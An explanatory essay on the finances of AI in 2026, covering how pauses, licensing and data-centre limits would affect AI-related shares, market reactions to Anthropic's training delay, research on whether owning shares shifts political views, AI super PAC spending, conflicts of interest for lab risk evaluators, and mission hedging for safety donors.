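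An investor who reasons this way would refuse to buy most large companies at today's prices. Aschenbrenner thinks more than 400 of the companies in the S&P 500 may end up with limited value. A memory maker with enormous profits now might still be worth owning. But the memory industry has long had booms and busts, and investors who expect an ordinary bust in three years would make the same calculation without any AGI forecast.

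Anthropic is the exception to the strategy, since a target valuation of $1.4 trillion makes sense only if the profits last. Aschenbrenner compared the labs to jet engine makers, which keep control over prices, according to 凤凰网's *AI股神”167页投资信引爆硅谷，马斯克亲自下场点评* (2026). He expects Anthropic and OpenAI together to take in more than $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027. Anthropic's annualized revenue was $81 billion in October 2026, and professional investors generally expect it to reach $120–200 billion by the end of 2027. His revenue forecast is a more direct reason to own the stake than the forecast of superintelligence.

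Aschenbrenner's fund has stopped borrowing and short selling for now, although he expects to resume short selling eventually and may take out smaller loans. According to Dina, he told clients he would accept volatility but never risk the fund's survival, even if its forecasts were completely wrong. Without loans, the fund can now hold its shares until 2028 if its clients stay, which it could not do in July.

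A letter to clients is partly a sales document, even though the fund is not taking new money. But outsiders can check its dated forecasts. According to 凤凰网, Aschenbrenner expects Claude to automate half of Anthropic's research and development by June 2027 and 95% by that November. He acknowledged that he had assumed the curve behind those dates, not fitted it to data.

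## Would slowing AI down cost these investors money?

A long pause on training new AI models would cost most of these investors a lot. A delay of a few weeks would cost them very little, and some rules, such as licences for frontier models, could raise the value of the labs they own. They can also lose money when AI advances without limits, because progress sometimes makes AI cheaper to build and run, which can reduce the spending that chip, memory and power companies profit from.

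### How each development would affect each holding

Prices already reflect what investors expect, so the table shows how each holding's value would probably change if a development surprised them. In the pause, every lab stops training models more capable than today's for at least a year. Under licensing, a lab needs government approval to train or release a frontier model. Disappointing demand means customers spend less on AI than its suppliers planned for.

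| Holding | Fast progress without limits | Pause on training | Licensing of frontier models | Cheap, efficient progress | Disappointing demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI processor makers | Gain | Loss | Small loss | Loss at first | Loss |
| Memory makers | Gain | Loss | Small loss | Loss at first | Heavy loss |
| AI cloud companies | Gain | Heavy loss | Small loss | Loss at first | Heavy loss |
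| Power companies | Gain | Loss | Little change | Loss at first | Loss |
| Shares in a leading lab | Gain if it keeps its lead | Depends on the length | Probably a gain | Unclear | Loss |
| Short position in software | Gain | Loss | Little change | Unclear | Probably a loss |
| Long-term government bonds | Probably a loss | Gain | Little change | Unclear | Gain |

A pause in training could cut chip sales by a larger percentage than the share of chips that labs use for training. Suppose a lab owns a million processors, trains new models on 400,000 of them, and needs another 200,000 each year to serve its growing number of customers. If training stops, the lab can switch the 400,000 to serving customers and buy no new ones for two years.

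Memory makers depend on shortages for their high profits. Suppose a chip costs $15 to make and sells for $100 while memory is scarce. If a small surplus halves the price, the profit per chip drops from $85 to $35, so the company earns less even if it sells as many chips as before. AI cloud companies are the most exposed to a pause or weak demand, because they borrowed to buy processors and owe the interest no matter how much they earn from renting them out.

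A lab's shareholders might welcome a short pause. Suppose a lab sells $80 billion of AI services a year and spends $35 billion running its models and $40 billion training new ones, leaving a $5 billion profit. If every lab stopped training, its profit would rise to $45 billion, and no rival could overtake it. But investors who pay $1.4 trillion for the company, 31 times that $45 billion, do so because they expect much better models. If profit stayed at $45 billion permanently, investors who want a 10% return would pay only $450 billion.

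Weak demand for AI would probably hurt short sellers of software stocks, as in July 2026, when software shares rose while chip shares fell. Cheap AI could hurt them if software companies add it to their products, or help them if those companies' customers use it to write their own programs.

Fast AI progress should lower bond prices if it raises growth or leads AI companies to borrow more, although bond prices have tended to rise around major model releases. A pause or weak demand would end much of that borrowing, which should raise bond prices, and savers who bet against bonds would then lose money.

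Most of these holdings gain from fast, unrestricted AI progress, so the claim that their owners profit only if AI advances unchecked is partly true. But unchecked progress can also hurt the same companies if it is cheap and efficient.

### When cheaper AI hurt chip makers

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a free model that came close to OpenAI's best reasoning model. DeepSeek had said that the computing for the final training run of R1's underlying model cost less than $6 million. On 27 January Nvidia's shares fell 17%, reducing its market value by almost $600 billion, the largest one-day loss for any company up to then. Shares in Vistra, a power producer in which Situational Awareness had held a position at the end of 2024, fell 28%.

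Investors sold because they feared that labs would need fewer chips and less electricity, not because anyone had restricted AI. Whether that fear was justified depends on how much more people use AI when it gets cheaper. If the cost of a task falls to a tenth, spending halves if people run five times as many tasks and doubles if they run twenty times as many. Nvidia's shares were setting records again by the summer, so investors who had kept them without borrowing recovered their losses.

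The Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, which tracks 30 large chip makers, fell 21% in July 2026. *Wall Street's favorite bet comes undone as chips whipsaw market* (Vlastelica, 2026) linked the sell-off to doubts about technology companies' spending plans and to the spread of open models, which can be cheaper to run and need less infrastructure. Investors were starting to question whether chip shares had passed their best days.

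### What caused the fall in October 2026?

AI shares fell in October mainly because investors doubted that spending on AI would pay off. According to 凤凰网's *美股10月收官大跌* (2026), the chip index lost more than 15% over the month, including 7.2% on 30 October alone. Yet of the 299 large US companies that had reported quarterly results by then, 82% had beaten forecasts. The site quotes Oliver Pursche of the advisory firm Wealthspire, who said the main question that week was whether AI investment would bring positive returns, and how soon.

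AI can hurt companies that investors think of as its winners, as happened at the end of October. Alphabet's shares fell 13% on 29 October after it reported slower growth in search advertising. Lang and Uberti (2026), in *The Week the Cracks in the AI Trade Grew Deeper*, attributed part of that slowdown to Google's own AI search mode. Amazon reported a plunge in free cash flow, the money left after investment. Intel forecast a long slump in sales of personal computers because the AI boom had made memory so expensive, and its shares fell 29% the next day. An investor who owned both Intel and memory makers would have lost money on Intel because of the same shortage that enriched the memory makers.

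Other accounts also emphasize prices and debt. AP's *The sell-off for tech stocks deepens* (2026) attributed the drop to worries that enthusiasm for AI had pushed shares too high, and Hedgeweek also cited financing needs.

Politics mattered more in the first week of November, after Democrats won both houses of Congress on the 3rd and voters in several states backed limits on data centres. *AI rout brewing before Democrats won US mid-terms* (Mawson, 2026) quotes the fund manager State Street as saying the election "accelerated a repricing already underway". Chip shares worldwide had already fallen 20% from their peak. State Street blamed the scale and financing of AI spending, high profit expectations and doubts about how companies would earn the money back.

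The chip index then fell 12.75% in election week. Together, the two falls would have cut $100 of chip shares to $80 before the vote and about $70 after it, so about a third of the loss came in election week. That is only a rough guide to the effect of politics, because the two figures cover different groups of companies and weak results from the chip companies Qualcomm and Arm also hurt shares that week. Some investors may also have sold in October because they expected the election result.

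### Limits on data centres

Votes on data-centre building offer the clearest test of what happens when voters slow AI down. *Wall Street's best post-midterm rally in 44 years lasted just one day* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Americans voted on 41 measures to restrain such building, and that most passed. On 4 November, after the vote, the US market rose, but shares in Vistra fell 14% and shares in Vertiv, which makes power and cooling equipment, fell 13%. Nvidia fell 3%, while shares in some of the largest technology companies, which pay for the data centres, rose.

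On 5 November the losses spread to most technology shares, and Micron and AMD each fell about 14%. Over the week, CoreWeave lost 15.4% and Nebius 16%, while Alphabet gained 2.1% (Baker 2026, *On the Money*).

In theory, owners of existing data centres could gain from such limits, because scarcity raises rents. Yet the former bitcoin miner IREN, whose main attraction is the power connections it already has, lost 9.7% that week. Investors apparently cared more about the sites these companies would be unable to build than about higher rents. CoreWeave had borrowed heavily to grow quickly, whereas Alphabet can cut construction spending and rely on its advertising revenue.

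*Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid* (Oreskovic, 2026) reported that the analyst Dan Ives expected at least 10% of the 800 to 1,000 AI data centres planned in the US never to be built and up to 20% to face long regulatory delays. Ives still expected the largest technology companies to spend more than $1 trillion in 2027, but thought growth in spending would peak that year rather than in 2028 or 2029. UBS estimated that pauses in construction could put about 30% of the US capacity due in 2028 at risk. Some of that capacity could move abroad, which would hurt American power companies more than chip makers.

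### How shares responded to Anthropic's calls to slow down

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development on Saturday 12 September 2026, and the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX agreed. AI shares fell around the world on Monday. *AI stocks fall after CEOs unite behind calls for slowdown* (Sunil, 2026) reports that investors feared an industry-wide slowdown would affect companies across the sector. SoftBank, whose largest bet is on OpenAI, fell 10%, and the memory maker SK Hynix fell more than 6%.

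On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment (how well the model follows people's intentions and values). Anthropic's shares had listed on 19 November at $83, which valued the company at about $1.1 trillion. They opened about 7% higher after the announcement (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*) and closed up 15.9%. The closing prices in the table come from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026). The September figures come from Sunil's report, which appeared before US markets closed.

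| Company | 14 September, after the call for a slowdown | 30 November, after Anthropic's delay |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Not yet listed | +15.9% |
| Micron | About −7% | +6.7% |
| Intel | −6% | +3.1% |
| Nvidia | More than −3% | +1.4% |

The different reactions make some sense. In September three rival companies seemed to agree on slowing down, which could have reduced orders for chips. In November one company delayed one training run, and its suppliers could expect to sell it the same chips in January. But chip shares rose even though Amodei's November essay also called for an industry-wide slowdown and laws to enforce it, as Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

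Many other things moved prices on 30 November. Anthropic's shares had risen 11% the previous Friday, before any announcement, after falling below their offer price earlier that week. *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승* (정, 2026) cited both confidence in the safety measures and bargain-hunting. There were also reports that Anthropic had found weaknesses in new encryption methods, which investors could have taken as a sign that its AI was more capable than they had thought. Alphabet rose 7.4% after a bank praised its latest model, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end higher last day of November as tech leads rebound* (2026).

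The delay's effect would have been hard to see on a day when Anthropic's market value rose by $190 billion. If the delay pushed back all of the company's future profits by six weeks, and investors wanted a 10% yearly return, the company would be worth about 1.1% less, or some $14 billion. The loss would be larger if rivals used the six weeks to win its customers. The rise is good evidence that investors didn't think the delay was a disaster, but it doesn't show that they liked it.

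The September fall did not last either. Nvidia's shares reached a record on 6 October (Bomey, 2026, *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff*). By 20 November they had fallen 47.5% from that peak, amid a leadership crisis, a reported accounting investigation and doubts about AI spending.

### Rules that protect established companies

A halt on building or training reduces orders for every supplier. Licensing can protect established labs, because much of its cost is fixed. Suppose testing, audits and security cost a lab $200 million a year. That would be 0.25% of sales for a lab that sells $80 billion a year, but half of sales for a start-up that sells $400 million. With fewer new rivals, the large lab could charge more, and it would gain further if the rules kept free open-weight models off the market. Chip makers would lose orders from start-ups that gave up.

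Amodei wants mandatory testing by government agencies or outside organisations they license. He would also block models that reach certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety. This second kind of rule affects the strongest labs first, so an established company could lose its lead.

The US government has already slowed AI down once, when the Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June 2026 to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. The department let them return on 1 July. That October, Lawfare, a legal publication, described the government's new powers over AI releases as a de facto licensing system. Anthropic was still private in June, so it had no daily share price to show how investors reacted. The interruption lasted less than three weeks, and the company's revenue kept growing rapidly.

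Strict chip export rules could lower the value of an investor's Nvidia shares while raising the value of their stake in Anthropic. On 16 April 2025, Nvidia's shares fell about 7% after it disclosed that the US government would require a licence to sell its H20 processor to China, and that this would cost it $5.5 billion. Some of that fall came from worries about tariffs, which pulled down the whole market that day. Nvidia's shares rose 4% on 15 July, when it said it expected to resume the sales. American labs may prefer strict export rules, since Chinese rivals with fewer chips find it harder to catch up.

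A lab that slows down alone can lose ground to rivals that keep training, while its suppliers can sell those rivals the chips it doesn't buy. If all labs stop together, none loses ground, but the suppliers have no other labs to sell to.

### Six weeks or three years

A longer delay costs more, and the cost grows fastest for companies that have borrowed. The table gives two examples, a lab whose profits all arrive late and a cloud company that has borrowed $10 billion at 10% to buy processors with a five-year useful life.

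| Length of delay | Fall in the lab's value, if investors want 10% a year | Share of the processors' life used up | Interest the cloud company owes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six weeks | 1% | 2% | $0.1 billion |
| One year | 9% | 20% | $1 billion |
| Three years | 25% | 60% | $3 billion |

A three-year delay would probably bankrupt the cloud company if customers didn't rent its processors for other work in the meantime, even if AGI arrived on schedule afterwards. If they did, the company would lose much less. The lab would be worth a quarter less, provided it had enough cash to wait.

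Savers who own call options could also lose money from a delay. An 18-month pause would use up half the life of a three-year option. Investors who borrow may have to sell even sooner, because a fall like the one on 14 September can trigger a margin call before anyone knows whether a slowdown will happen.

Short delays can also add up if labs have to repeat them. Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help develop the next, and Amodei has suggested a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days for the whole industry. If a lab produces a new generation every six months and can't start on the next without the newest model's help, a 90-day wait would stretch the cycle to about nine months, and the lab would produce four generations in three years instead of six. Its suppliers would lose less if it kept buying processors during each wait to serve its customers.

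## Does owning AI assets change what people want done about AI?

Owning AI shares may make people slightly more wary of regulating AI, but nobody seems to have tested this directly. The best evidence comes from experiments in which economists gave people other shares at random, which modestly shifted their political views. In US politics, some of the biggest AI investors have funded campaigns against strict regulation, while other people with large stakes in AI have funded campaigns for it.

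Large owners of AI shares have a stronger financial reason to act on AI policy than small owners do. Suppose a law would cut the value of AI shares by 5%. A saver with $100,000 of them would lose $5,000, but one person's vote or letter almost never decides whether a law passes, so the saver has little financial reason to fight it. Ownership is therefore likely to affect a small saver's politics only by changing what the saver thinks is right. An investor with $10 billion of AI shares would lose $500 million, so spending $25 million against the law would pay off if it lowered the chance of the law passing by more than five percentage points. That investor has a reason to act even if owning the shares never changes their opinions.

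### Experiments that gave people shares

Shareholders already differ from other people in their politics. *How do Markets Shape Preferences* (Margalit and Shayo, 2017) cites a survey in which 66% of investors wanted a lower capital gains tax, compared with 46% of non-investors. But the two groups also differ in age and income, and the investors may have held this view before they bought any shares.

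In *Valuing Peace*, Jha and Shayo (2019) avoided this problem by randomly choosing who was offered assets before Israel's March 2015 election. They offered 1,036 of 1,345 Jewish Israeli voters either assets worth about $50 or $100 or vouchers to buy such assets. The other 309 got nothing. Nearly all the assets tracked Israeli or Palestinian companies and share indexes. For up to seven weeks, participants could trade a tenth of their holding each week, and anyone who didn't enter a decision lost that tenth. The economists asked about politics in separate surveys so that participants wouldn't connect them to the investment study. When they later asked what researchers could learn from the investment study, only one of the 840 people who took part mentioned the elections.

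In Israel the main divide between left and right is over the conflict with the Palestinians. The left favours restarting peace talks, and the right is sceptical of them.

| Vote in 2015 | Voters offered no assets | Voters offered assets |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 24.8% | 30.9% |
| Right | 35.8% | 31.2% |

After adjusting for past votes, age, income and other characteristics, Jha and Shayo estimate that the left gained 5.9 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 to 10 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but the true effect could be small. The right's loss of 4.4 points had a p-value of 0.066, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. The sample also had about twice the normal proportion of centrist voters, who switch sides more easily. When Jha and Shayo reweighted it to match the electorate, the left's gain fell to 4.3 points and the right's loss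 grew to 5.1. Voting intentions still differed between the groups a year later.

Financial self-interest doesn't explain the result. Peace overtures tend to raise Israeli and Palestinian share prices, so participants who still held assets on election day had a small financial reason to vote for the left. But about a third of the participants had to cash out the weekend before the vote, and their votes shifted at least as much as everyone else's. Jha and Shayo think following the market made people more aware of what the conflict costs the economy. Participants also became more optimistic about what a peace agreement would do for Israel's economy. The economists call this part of their analysis exploratory because it relies on smaller groups and on attitudes as well as votes.

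In *How financial markets shape social values and political views* (2021), Margalit and Shayo tested how investing affects attitudes to the economy. They ran a six-week experiment in England in 2016 with about 2,700 adults, 60% of whom had never invested in shares. Some participants received £50 to invest in companies such as Apple and Rolls-Royce. Others invested imaginary money, or put real money into assets that followed the results of American baseball teams. A control group invested nothing.

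People who invested real money in real companies moved to the right in their attitudes to inequality, redistribution and the role of luck in success. The shift was 11–14% of the gap between Labour and Conservative voters. If Labour voters averaged 30 on a 100-point scale and Conservative voters averaged 70, the shift would be about five points. The baseball investors moved less, and chance could explain their shift. The economists detected no effect from investing imaginary money.

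The people who owned real shares also moved to the right on market regulation and taxation. Roughly 32% of them supported letting people invest national insurance savings, which fund the state pension, in the stock market, compared with 24% of the control group, a difference of 7.5 points. Their views on unemployment benefits didn't change. How well the investments performed made little difference, and most of the shift in values remained a year later.

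### Would AI shares have the same effect?

Someone whose first investment is a few Anthropic shares resembles the people in these experiments, most of whom held a small stake and had little investing experience. If the English result carried over, owning the shares might make that person less supportive of regulating companies in general, and therefore of regulating AI.

The Israeli result makes it less certain which way owning AI assets would shift people's views. People there moved towards the policy that seemed to reduce a risk to the whole economy. A new shareholder who starts following AI news might read about rising productivity, but might also read about cyberattacks and lost jobs and end up wanting more oversight.

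The experiments are a poor guide to people who bought AI shares because they expect AGI soon. Many of them followed AI closely before they invested, so they would learn less from owning the shares. They also hold far more than £50. In Israel, $50 had almost as much effect as $100, but the effect of $1 million is unknown.

An effect of this size could also be too small to change policy except in a close vote. If 60% of voters supported a pause on training, and giving every voter AI shares reduced that support by five points, 55% would still be in favour.

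Share prices might also affect what people want done about AI. In the US, support for letting people invest their public pension contributions in shares has tended to rise with the stock market, and to fall even more sharply when the market drops, according to research that Margalit and Shayo cite. If attitudes to AI behaved the same way, the fall in AI shares in autumn 2026 would have made voters keener on regulation. But many other things changed during the periods that research covered, and investment returns made little difference in the English experiment.

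Researchers could test this directly by giving some randomly chosen people $100 of AI shares and others $100 of a fund that owns no AI companies, then asking both groups about data centres, licensing and a pause in a survey that seemed unrelated. For an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference, they would need about 1,600 people in each group, so the assets would cost about $320,000. Comparing the votes of members of Congress who own AI shares with the votes of those who don't would be cheaper but much less informative, because a member who already likes technology companies might both buy their shares and vote against regulating them.

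### What AI investors did in the 2026 elections

Spending on the November 2026 US elections is the clearest record of AI investors acting on their views. In August 2025, Fortune (2025) reported the launch of Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money directly to candidates. The network supports candidates from both parties and wants a single set of national AI rules that would override stricter state laws.

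Four people gave most of Leading the Future's money. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a page in the writer Molly White's database of election filings, puts the total raised at $80.8 million. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who founded a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, gave $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million between them.

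The network claims to have raised much more. NOTUS (2026) reported $125 million for the second half of 2025 alone, and Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* later gave a total of more than $140 million. The $125 million included money raised by nonprofit groups. Leading the Future's nonprofit affiliate, Build American AI, doesn't have to name its donors, which may account for much of the roughly $60 million difference.

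A rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic gave its nonprofit arm $20 million, and Dario Amodei gave $1 million to its super PAC. Employees of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI together gave that super PAC more than $2 million, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) notes that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from using its gift on elections. But a gift that pays for public education can free other donors' money for campaigns, and the nonprofit sent nearly $10 million to one of its super PACs in a single quarter.

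The two sides spent similar amounts on candidates. By White's count, AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats. Leading the Future spent $37.3 million of that, which leaves about $42 million for Public First and any smaller groups.

The two networks' most expensive clash was the June Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, while Public First spent about $15 million supporting him (Stan 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

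According to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections* (2026), Leading the Future supported the final RAISE Act after New York's governor had weakened its reporting requirements and penalties, and opposed Bores largely because he had pushed for a stricter version. Public First's leader, Brad Carson, said he could accept federal rules that override state laws if they were comprehensive. Both networks accept some regulation, but they disagree about how strict it should be and what should happen to state laws in the meantime.

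Both networks became more cautious in the general election. In late October, Sledge calculated that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future's largest spending on such a race was $4.8 million to support Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". The same night, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures. Chow (2026) reported in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that anger over data centres helped Democrats win. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

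Leading the Future's record looks better if every race counts equally. By July, 25 of the 28 candidates it had backed had won their primaries. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, explains why such figures mislead, using the example of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency network that Leading the Future modelled itself on. Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. It raised its win rate by spending fairly small sums on races its candidates would have won anyway, while about half of the $154.5 million it spent supported candidates who lost.

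The donations don't show whether ownership shaped anyone's opinions. Andreessen may oppose strict rules because he owns stakes in AI companies, or he may own them because he has long believed that technology should develop freely. Either way, people with billions at stake gave tens of millions, which fits the arithmetic at the start of this section.

Short timelines don't explain much of the spending either. The leaders of Leading the Future talk about jobs and competition with China, and one of them, Josh Vlasto, told CNBC that it was "still the early innings of the technology". Andreessen and Horowitz don't present their investments as bets on AGI by a particular year. Brockman comes closer, because OpenAI's purpose is to build AGI. Neither Aschenbrenner nor his fund is on Citation Needed's list of the network's top donors. An investor who expects AI to be an ordinary, profitable industry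 has the same reason to oppose costly rules as one who expects AGI in 2028.

Amodei, who does expect extremely powerful AI within a few years, funded the other side. This is some evidence that owning a large stake in a lab doesn't determine a person's politics. The evidence would be stronger if stricter rules clearly hurt Anthropic, but licensing could protect established labs from new competitors. The $20 million was also a small sacrifice, about 0.002% of what Anthropic was worth when it listed.

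### What Aschenbrenner has argued for

Leopold Aschenbrenner's case is a poor test of whether running an AGI fund changes a person's politics. He launched the fund alongside his 2024 essays, so they can't serve as a record of his views before he had a financial interest.

In them, he rejected calls for an indefinite pause. He wanted the US to build its largest computing clusters at home and to loosen the rules that slow the building of power plants and transmission lines, which would help the kinds of company his fund later invested in. He also called for much stricter security at the labs to stop China from stealing their models, and argued that the US should use part of any lead over China to make the technology safe. He expected the government to take charge of building AGI by 2027 or 2028, in partnership with the labs and cloud companies, and thought no start-up should be trusted with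 superintelligence.

Some of these proposals could hurt a lab's shareholders. Strict security slows research, and a government that runs the most important AI project may not let private owners keep most of the profits. Aschenbrenner later put much of his fund into Anthropic, so he either stopped expecting a government project on those terms or thought shareholders would do well under it.

Since then, the public has heard from him mainly through the fund's filings and letters to clients. Press accounts of his November 2026 letter focused on when superintelligence will arrive and which companies will survive it, and give little basis for judging whether two years of managing other people's money have changed what he wants governments to do.

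### Should people who judge AI's risks own AI shares?

A conflict of interest could matter more inside an AI lab than in an election, because a few employees help decide whether a model is safe to release. AI companies pay most of their staff partly in shares, which would probably lose value if the company stopped releasing models. Since 2024, some people who worry about AI have argued that labs should pay risk evaluators in cash, so that none of them would lose a large amount of money by reporting a danger.

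Cost isn't a serious obstacle to paying evaluators in cash instead of shares. One estimate put a mid-level engineer's pay at $800,000–900,000 a year, about two-thirds of it in shares. Switching a thousand such people to cash would cost a company nearly $600 million a year, but switching 50 evaluators would cost less than $30 million. Deciding who counts as an evaluator would be harder, because senior managers usually make the final decision after an evaluation, and they tend to own the most shares.

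Critics of the idea reply that owning shares makes a warning more believable. If an evaluator who owns $2 million of company shares says a model is too dangerous to release, colleagues know the warning could cost the evaluator money. An evaluator paid in cash has less to lose from a false alarm. The invented figures below cover both kinds of evaluator and 100 models, 20 of them dangerous.

| | Evaluator paid in cash | Evaluator who owns shares |
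|---|---|---|
| Warnings about the 20 dangerous models | 18 | 12 |
| Warnings about the 80 safe models | 8 | 2 |
| Chance that a model is dangerous after a warning | 69% | 86% |
| Dangerous models that pass without a warning | 2 | 8 |

The critics are right that the shareholder's warnings are more credible, but that is because the shareholder gives fewer of them. The shareholder also lets four times as many dangerous models through. Whether paying in shares is worthwhile depends on how the company responds to warnings. If managers ignore the cash-paid evaluator but listen to the shareholder, shares could lead to safer decisions. If the company has committed in advance to stopping whenever an evaluator objects, it gains nothing from the extra credibility and should pay cash.

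How much people trust a shareholder's warning also depends on who hears it. An evaluator inside a company can tell colleagues that a delay will lower the value of everyone's shares, including the evaluator's own. But many outsiders suspect that labs talk about extinction to make their products sound powerful. They can't easily tell which warnings would lose the speaker money, so they may find it easier to trust someone who owns no shares.

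Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher known for his writing on AI risk, already held shares in listed AI companies when he moved to Anthropic to work on the character and values of its model Claude. He said he would arrange his finances so that he could afford to leave Anthropic, or for all these shares to lose value. A critic asked why he would accept Anthropic shares at all, and added that people with influence over risk assessments should ideally sell their other AI shares too.

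Carlsmith agreed that the conflict was real, and that it could bias him or make him want something different from what was best for the world. He planned to accept the shares for now and reconsider later. The shares could fund large donations, and he also gave weight to his own security, his freedom to change careers and his ability to help his family.

Another Anthropic employee, who had pledged half of their shares to charity, thought the shares influenced their judgement very little compared with their friends, their colleagues and living in a community that thinks about AI in a particular way. The employee said they had never considered the value of their shares when arguing for something that would cost Anthropic money. A reader fairly objected that people don't notice everything that influences them. In the Israeli experiment, too, almost none of the participants connected their shares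 with politics, yet their votes changed.

The employee's argument about donations was better. Colleagues who care about the same causes have pledged far more shares than any one person owns, so someone who gave up their own shares would still want Anthropic to succeed for the sake of those causes. Paying evaluators in cash can't remove that motive.

Shares in other AI companies create a smaller conflict for a lab's evaluator, because the evaluator has much less influence over their price. Suppose an evaluator owns $1 million of Anthropic shares and $1 million of Nvidia shares, and a warning delays Anthropic's next model. If Anthropic's shares fell by 5% and Nvidia's by 0.1%, the evaluator would lose $50,000 on Anthropic and $1,000 on Nvidia.

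The case for paying evaluators in cash is also a case for members of Congress and regulators to sell their chip and power shares, because a nationwide pause could hurt Nvidia as much as any lab. Selling all their AI holdings would be difficult, since AI companies make up so much of the stock market that even an ordinary index fund includes them.

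## Does it make sense for people who fear AI to own AI companies?

Owning some listed AI shares can make sense for people who give money to AI safety, if they can sell the shares while the money is still useful. The case is weaker for donors whose wealth already depends on one AI company, as many donors' wealth now depends on Anthropic. It is weakest for people who buy new shares from a young AI company, because the company can spend their money on building AI faster.

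### How oil shares could help a climate charity

The economist Brigitte Roth Tran introduced mission hedging, arguing that foundations may do best to invest in companies they oppose. In 2018 Hauke Hillebrandt extended the idea to other causes, including AI, and illustrated it with a climate foundation that has $1 million and spends its investment profits on climate projects. In his example, the planet is equally likely to warm by 1°C or 4°C. Oil companies earn more in the hotter world because people have burned more oil.

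| | 1°C of warming | 4°C of warming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit from an ordinary portfolio | $50,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Profit from oil shares | $10,000 | $60,000 | $35,000 |
| Years of healthy life gained per $1,000 | 10 | 100 | 55 |
| Healthy years gained, ordinary portfolio | 500 | 5,000 | 2,750 |
| Healthy years gained, oil shares | 100 | 6,000 | 3,050 |

The oil shares earn $15,000 less on average but do about 11% more good. Harris and Dickens (2022), in *When to diversify?*, split such a result into two parts:

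expected good = average money × average good per dollar + covariance

The covariance measures how strongly the money and the good done per dollar rise and fall together. For the oil shares, multiplying the averages gives 35 × 55 = 1,925 healthy years, and the covariance adds 1,125. The ordinary portfolio earns the same in both worlds, so its covariance is zero.

The result depends heavily on the increase from 10 healthy years to 100. If $1,000 bought only 40 healthy years in the hotter world, the two portfolios would do equally well. Hedging is therefore better in this example only if a dollar does more than four times as much good in the hotter world.

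The money also has to be useful when it arrives. As *Mission correlation, more than just hedging* points out, a donor should want more money in the worlds where each dollar does more good, which are not always the worst ones. If 4°C of warming were too much for any project to help, the oil profits would be wasted. Similarly, AI shares might make a donor rich in a world where AI advanced too fast for safety research to keep up. A donor who expected that would want more money in the worlds where AI advances slowly enough for research to help.

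### Do AI shares follow AI progress?

Michael Dickens tested the idea on AI. Dickens (2022), in *Philanthropists Probably Shouldn’t Mission-Hedge AI Progress*, asked where safety donors should move their next dollar: into AI shares, or into a diversified portfolio bought partly with borrowed money. The model's main version values that dollar as follows:

value of one more dollar = b × W^(−γ)

Here b is AI progress, W is the donors' wealth, and γ is risk aversion, set at 1.5. A dollar does twice as much good if b doubles, but about a third as much if W doubles.

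Dickens justifies the link between b and the value of money by modeling safety research as drawing ideas from an urn, starting with the most promising. If transformative AI is 30 years away, someone else will probably draw the same idea later, so funding it now adds little. If it is 10 years away, funding the idea now is worth about three times as much.

The next input is how much AI progress varies from year to year, since there is little to hedge if it is steady. Dickens found that industry revenues varied by 18–20% a year, scores on AI benchmarks by about 15%, and forecasts of AGI's arrival on Metaculus by 4–9%. To measure progress from forecasts, Dickens divided 1 by the number of years until AGI. Forecasts are now less stable. The same method applied to Kokotajlo's forecast for automated coding gives a jump of about 70% in the first quarter of 2026 alone, although one person's forecast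 varies more than a crowd's.

The shares also have to move with AI progress, so Dickens measured the correlation between them.

| Measure of AI progress | Correlation with chip shares | Correlation with the S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores, 2008–2021 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Computing power used to train models, 2012–2021 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Size of models, 2012–2021 | 0.52 | 0.50 |

Chip shares did little better than the whole market. Dickens thought a correlation of 0.5 was about the most that any hedge could achieve. The data stop before ChatGPT, when chip makers depended much less on AI, so the correlation may be higher now. But two events in 2026 give reason to doubt this. The chip index fell 21% in July without any sign that AI progress had slowed, and Anthropic's shares rose 16% on the day it announced that it would delay its next model.

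### Why borrowing usually won

Dickens found that hedging usually did worse than the diversified portfolio, mainly because of borrowing. A portfolio of the world's shares and bonds has much smaller swings than AI shares, so an investor willing to accept swings of 30% a year can borrow to buy more of it. The table uses Dickens's assumptions, including a 2% cost of borrowing.

| Portfolio | Yearly return | Yearly volatility | Return after borrowing to reach 30% volatility |
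|---|---|---|---|
| World shares and bonds | 5% | 9% | 12% |
| AI shares | 7% | 25% | 8% |
| Factor portfolio | 9% | 13% | 18% |

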